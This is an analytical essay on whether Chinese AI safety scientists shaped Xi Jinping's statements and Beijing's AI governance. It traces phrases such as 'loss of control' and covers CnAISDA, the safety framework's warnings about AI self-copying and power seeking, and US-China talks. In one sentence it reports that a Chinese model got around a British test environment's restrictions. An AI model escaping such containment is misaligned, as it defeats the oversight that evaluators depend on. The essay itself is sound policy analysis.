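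This is close to what Yao and Zeng have said for years. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Sheehan's judgement that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. The post adds that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. This looser reading is less comforting because the same sentence mentions a threat to human survival, which a mere burst of progress would not usually pose.

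The essay's authority depends partly on who wrote it. The byline is Qing Yuan (青原), with no affiliation. Tsai Wen-hsuan, a political scientist at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, has explained that such names in the Party press often stand for the writing group of an institution or a senior politician. The Party's Organisation Department, for example, signs as Zhong Zuwen (仲祖文), a pun on its title. The journal does not make clear whether Qing Yuan is a group of this kind, an editor or an outside scholar.

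The sentence was deliberate, however. Qiushi's website published a shorter version on 27 November that kept the warning about human survival and dropped the proposals, so the editors were willing to repeat the idea. The journal is too closely supervised for them to print it against the leadership's wishes. The warning is therefore acceptable to say in the Party, but its publication does not make it the Politburo's view, and Xi has not said anything as strong in public.

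The essay's proposals are also much milder than its diagnosis. The author wants "red lines" and AI that always stays under human control, but also room for industry to experiment, and does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay proposes starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, because full agreement is out of reach for now. This is sensible enough as diplomacy, but cooperation on weather warnings would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

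### Where four phrases came from

If the scientists shaped these texts, the texts might contain some of their wording. Four phrases are worth tracing. Each is good evidence of influence only if the scientists used it before it appeared in these texts, the Party was not already using it, and both groups mean the same thing by it.

Singer thinks Xi borrowed the phrase "global public good", and the scientists did use it earlier, in the Oxford and Venice statements and in a July 2024 report with Xue as lead author. But in April 2025 Xi called AI an *international* public good (国际公共产品), while the word in the Chinese text of the Venice statement is *global*. ChinaTalk noticed that Xinhua's English report had blurred the difference.

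Xi's version was also not new to the Party, since Chinese officials had for years used the same term for the Belt and Road Initiative, the country's overseas infrastructure programme. The scientists meant that every country gains when someone prevents a catastrophe, whereas Xi meant that every country can gain from AI itself. In the Shanghai speech he again spoke of "international public goods relating to AI", then listed Chinese initiatives, most of them to help other countries build up their own AI. ChinaTalk's author still finds it plausible that the scientists' phrase influenced Xi's. That is possible, but the evidence is too weak to show that he "directly borrowed" it.

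The phrase "early warning" at first seems to be stronger evidence of the scientists' influence. The Venice signatories called for early-warning thresholds in September 2024. In February 2025, a CnAISDA document proposed them for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Xi called for early warning of risks two months later. ChinaTalk concludes that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "clearly" resonating with the top leadership.

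Wagner and Zhou give a reason to doubt the word "clearly". They agree that Xi's exact wording was new, but found similar mechanisms in the 2021 ethical norms for AI and in the February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. Chinese officials have long wanted early warning of floods and epidemics. The Venice thresholds apply to a model's capabilities, while Xi's warning system could equally be used to detect fraud or power cuts. If a scientist helped, Xue is the most likely candidate, because he specialises in emergency management and chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms.

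Those norms also contain the closest match of the four. They require AI to stay under human control at all times, and in July 2026 Xi asked governments to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Xue's committee used the phrase five years before him, but it did so as an arm of the science ministry, and by 2026 a speechwriter could have taken the words from any of several official documents. Xi had also already asked for "controllable" AI in 2018. The phrase shows that Xue can put lasting wording into a ministry's text, but not that Xi heard it from him.

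It is also unclear what Xi wants people to control. Arcesati points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that "controllability" (可控) in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought an essay published in the Party's top theory journal the day before the Shanghai speech suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power. Alignment researchers, who try to make an AI system's goals match its designers' intentions, mostly have the narrower worry that a capable system will resist correction.

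"Loss of control" (失控) is harder to confuse with censorship or chip policy. Arcesati considers the July speech Xi's first known use of the term about AI specifically, and she thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. "Inherent" (内生) risks may also refer to such systems, because these risks arise inside the technology and could include flaws in a model's design. But she doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as the international AI safety community uses the word.

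Xi's use of 失控 ("loss of control") is closer to the scientists' meaning, but how the word reached his speech cannot be traced. Yao, Zeng and their colleagues had warned of loss of control for years, and so had foreign researchers. 失控 is also an ordinary Chinese word that can describe a skidding car. It appeared in the Party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, before Xi's speech. In a dialogue with Zeng published there on 9 January 2026, the commentator Peng Fei asked how the world could keep blind competition over superintelligence from leading to 失控. Xi raised the subject with the Politburo the same month, but no public source connects the two events.

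Officials did not treat the phrase as the main message of the July speech. The foreign ministry's long summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the "inherent and secondary risks" and the demand for human control, but leaves out the sentence on loss of control.

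## What the government has done, and the rival explanations

Speeches are easy for a government to make, so its decisions are a stricter test of the scientists' influence. Their clearest gain is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng helped to build.

### How China got a safety institute

The model for a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. In November 2023 Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where China signed a declaration on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the summit, government bodies that test powerful models and study their dangers. According to Singer and colleagues, a group of well-connected Chinese experts then wanted their own institute, partly to join the international discussion.

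For months nothing suggested that Beijing would agree. In June 2024, the US-based researcher Max Tegmark raised the idea at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight a month later. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then rushed to found institutions, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's eventual Chinese name.

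CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event that Xue's institute and Yao's Qi Zhi Institute hosted at the Paris AI Action Summit. It is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose among the rivals. Tsinghua is at its centre and supplies its address and telephone number. Other members include the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, is also a member despite having little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent development interests.

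Fu Ying has written that the government supported the network's founding, without saying which department. Singer and colleagues think it could have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. They found no separate staff, research teams or budget for the network, whereas Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do. This description dates from June 2025, four months after the launch, so the network may have grown since.

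Much about CnAISDA suggests it was meant for a foreign audience. Its website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses them. The early-warning thresholds its founders proposed in Paris appear only in the English version of their document, where the Chinese version has only "early warning" (预警). The Chinese wording is weaker because almost any monitoring counts as early warning, whereas a regulator can enforce a threshold.

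The scientists still seem to have shaped what the network talks about. France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025 without discussing the possibility that people might struggle to control advanced AI. A month later, CnAISDA's founders wrote about existential risk. Beijing could have gained a place in international discussions without mentioning that risk, so wanting a place doesn't by itself explain why the founders raised it.

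### What Beijing has adopted

For most of what the IDAIS signatories ask of governments, there is a Chinese measure that at least resembles it.

| IDAIS request | Closest Chinese measure | Binding? | About loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Yes | No, mainly politically sensitive content |
| Have developers show that systems are safe | Commitments by 17 companies | No | Unclear |
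| Set red lines on self-copying and power seeking | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | No | Yes |
| Keep the ability to shut systems down | Guidelines on AI agents, 2026 | Less firmly than a law | Partly |
| Report incidents to other states | Incident channel with the US, agreed in 2026 | Only an agreement to set it up | Unclear |
| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | None known | – | – |

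Beijing's strictest AI rules concern content. It regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022. Its 2023 rules require providers of generative AI to assess their services, mostly to keep politically sensitive material out of AI answers. Even for these rules, the final version was less restrictive than the draft and gave equal weight to development and anquan (safety or security).

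The texts on loss of control are softer but surprisingly frank. The AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Six months earlier, Yao, Xue and the other signatories in Beijing had drawn red lines against AI copying itself without approval or unduly seeking power.

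The overlap is better evidence of influence than any phrase in Xi's speeches, because self-copying AI has nothing to do with censorship or chip policy. But it isn't proof, because the drafters could have taken these dangers from elsewhere. Foreign researchers had discussed all of them for years, and the signatories in Beijing did not mention self-awareness.

The Cyberspace Administration released an expanded version of the framework in September 2025. It added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in an AI system's intelligence, and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert later explained on the regulator's website that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. That explanation was public by mid-September 2026, so the November essay in Qiushi was not the first such warning in an official outlet. However, the framework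 does not forbid anything.

The commitments by 17 companies also followed a foreign model. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers from several countries pledged to define levels of risk at which they would take safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined in 2025. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry adapted the idea into its own set of commitments, which DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed. Singer and colleagues count this as a clear victory for the safety group, but it is a modest one, since the pledges are voluntary and outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies keep them.

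The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more practical. The cyberspace regulator and other agencies want developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. They also want users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and the manipulation of algorithms. They would apply to an agent that deletes a company's files as well as to one that resists a shutdown, so much of what they cover has little to do with the scientists' worst fears.

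China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on legislation. On 3 November the planning agency promised to speed up the legislation itself and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news outlet ifeng. Such a law could give the framework's warnings some force, or it could mostly gather the existing rules on content and data in one place.

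### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers "pace the frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, which Thorbecke calls rare. China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times attacked Anthropic's call as a Cold War tactic. At the same time, Beijing was warning that AI threatened China's political, economic and social stability (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

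Yao and Zhang had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Zeng had said in February that it was better to slow down a bit, but Beijing turned down a proposal in that spirit. This counts against the scientists having strong influence. The refusal is weaker evidence of whether China's leaders fear loss of control, because a country that is behind has good reason to distrust a slowdown proposed by the country ahead. Americans reason in much the same way. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing that the US cannot slow down unless China does, and that China will not.

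In his September essay for the Cyberspace Administration's journal, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named six dangers, which the financial site JRJ summarised in Chinese:

- hostile forces use deepfakes and automated commenters against the political system and its ideology;
- AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and faster;
- foreign spies collect more data, and careless users leak it to foreign AI products;
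- other countries monopolise the technology through export controls, standards and closed models;
- opaque algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws strain the governance of society;
- AI transforms warfare.

Chen did not include loss of control among these dangers. He came closest when he mentioned open-source agents, but his worry was that outsiders could take over a user's device, so the danger still comes from people. On cyberattacks, he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

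In his fourth item, which deserves more attention than it got, Chen counts foreign limits on China's access to technology as a *risk of AI*. A minister who sees them this way is unlikely to welcome slower AI development. Chen also presented the essay as an application of Xi's instructions. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, he treats innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". Yao and Zeng would put security first, at least for the most powerful systems.

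### What Xi and Trump agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump's public position on AI talks with China changed several times that autumn. On 24 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). According to China's record of the talks, however, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

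Two days later the governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The IDAIS signatories had long asked states to share news of incidents, but governments also set up hotlines without advice from computer scientists. By 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

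The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Trump announced that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs quotes both remarks and notes that China's record adds little.

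In Xinhua's official record, Xi discusses AI in one sentence, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. He says China and the US should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the anquan risks of AI and always keep it under human control. The record contains no agreement on this proposal and no guardrails. Trump suggests cooperating on "superintelligence" (超级智能), but the term probably translates "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI in general. The only agreement in the record is to draw up an action plan for relations as a whole.

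Trump may have been describing a private understanding, or interpreting Xi's sentence generously. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, found few results beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. The meeting is therefore weak evidence of a deal on AI, but somewhat better evidence that Xi cares about the subject, since he chose to raise human control with an American president who had shown little interest in it.

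### Why the leadership is paying more attention

The scientists may simply have persuaded people. They would not have needed to meet Xi, since thinkers outside government help inspire and frame policy, as Logogram argues. If so, official texts should contain ideas that the scientists raised first and that serve no other Party purpose. The 2024 framework fits well, as does an article that a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote for the People's Daily after the Third Plenum, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models. But persuaded leaders should also eventually make some sacrifices, such as holding back a dangerous Chinese model. No such case is public, and Beijing's response to the calls for a slowdown counts against this explanation.

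Singer and colleagues favour the explanation that Beijing backed CnAISDA to gain a seat in global AI governance. China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before Bletchley, and by the Paris summit ten jurisdictions had safety institutes. A government with this motive would say a lot abroad but demand little at home. CnAISDA, which has an English website and no budget, fits this pattern well. So do Xi's proposals to Trump and the Chinese ambassador's warning in Washington in March 2025 that AI could open "Pandora's box". Diplomacy does not explain why the cyberspace regulator would tell Chinese developers to make sure they can stop their own agents, or publish warnings about human survival for Chinese readers.

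Another explanation is that the security services have their own reasons to worry about AI, because it makes the subversion, espionage and sabotage they already fear easier. If so, the leadership would talk about anquan more and more without ever taking up the scientists' arguments, and its firmest rules would cover information, data and networks. Chen's list and the rules of 2021 to 2023 closely match that pattern. This explanation gives the scientists the smallest role, and it accounts for most of what Beijing has made compulsory. It doesn't easily account for the framework, because a ministry that worries about foreign spies gains little from a scenario in which software competes with humanity for control.

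Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group points to China's own progress, because the risks become domestic as Chinese models near the frontier. Singer and colleagues similarly argue that a disaster could now begin in a Chinese laboratory, which would worry Beijing more than a foreign product that its citizens cannot easily access. DeepSeek's success brought its founder, Liang Wenfeng, meetings with Xi and the premier in early 2025. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

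Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, although its head, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red line against unapproved self-improvement. Officials have some reason to be concerned about the conflict between that plan and his pledge.

If Lu is right, official concern should grow as Chinese AI becomes more capable, and rules should follow what Chinese companies build. The guidelines on agents and the promise of faster legislation both fit this explanation. But domestic progress can explain only why concern grew, not why it began, because the Cyberspace Administration's framework described AI escaping control four months before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

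These explanations can all be true. The diplomats may have wanted a Chinese institute to gain a seat in international discussions, and the scientists may then have written existential risk into its founding document. An official who wants closer supervision of AI companies for political reasons can justify it in the scientists' terms, and the scientists can benefit from the system of supervision that results. Some of CnAISDA's members already test models both for answers that harm China's national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals.
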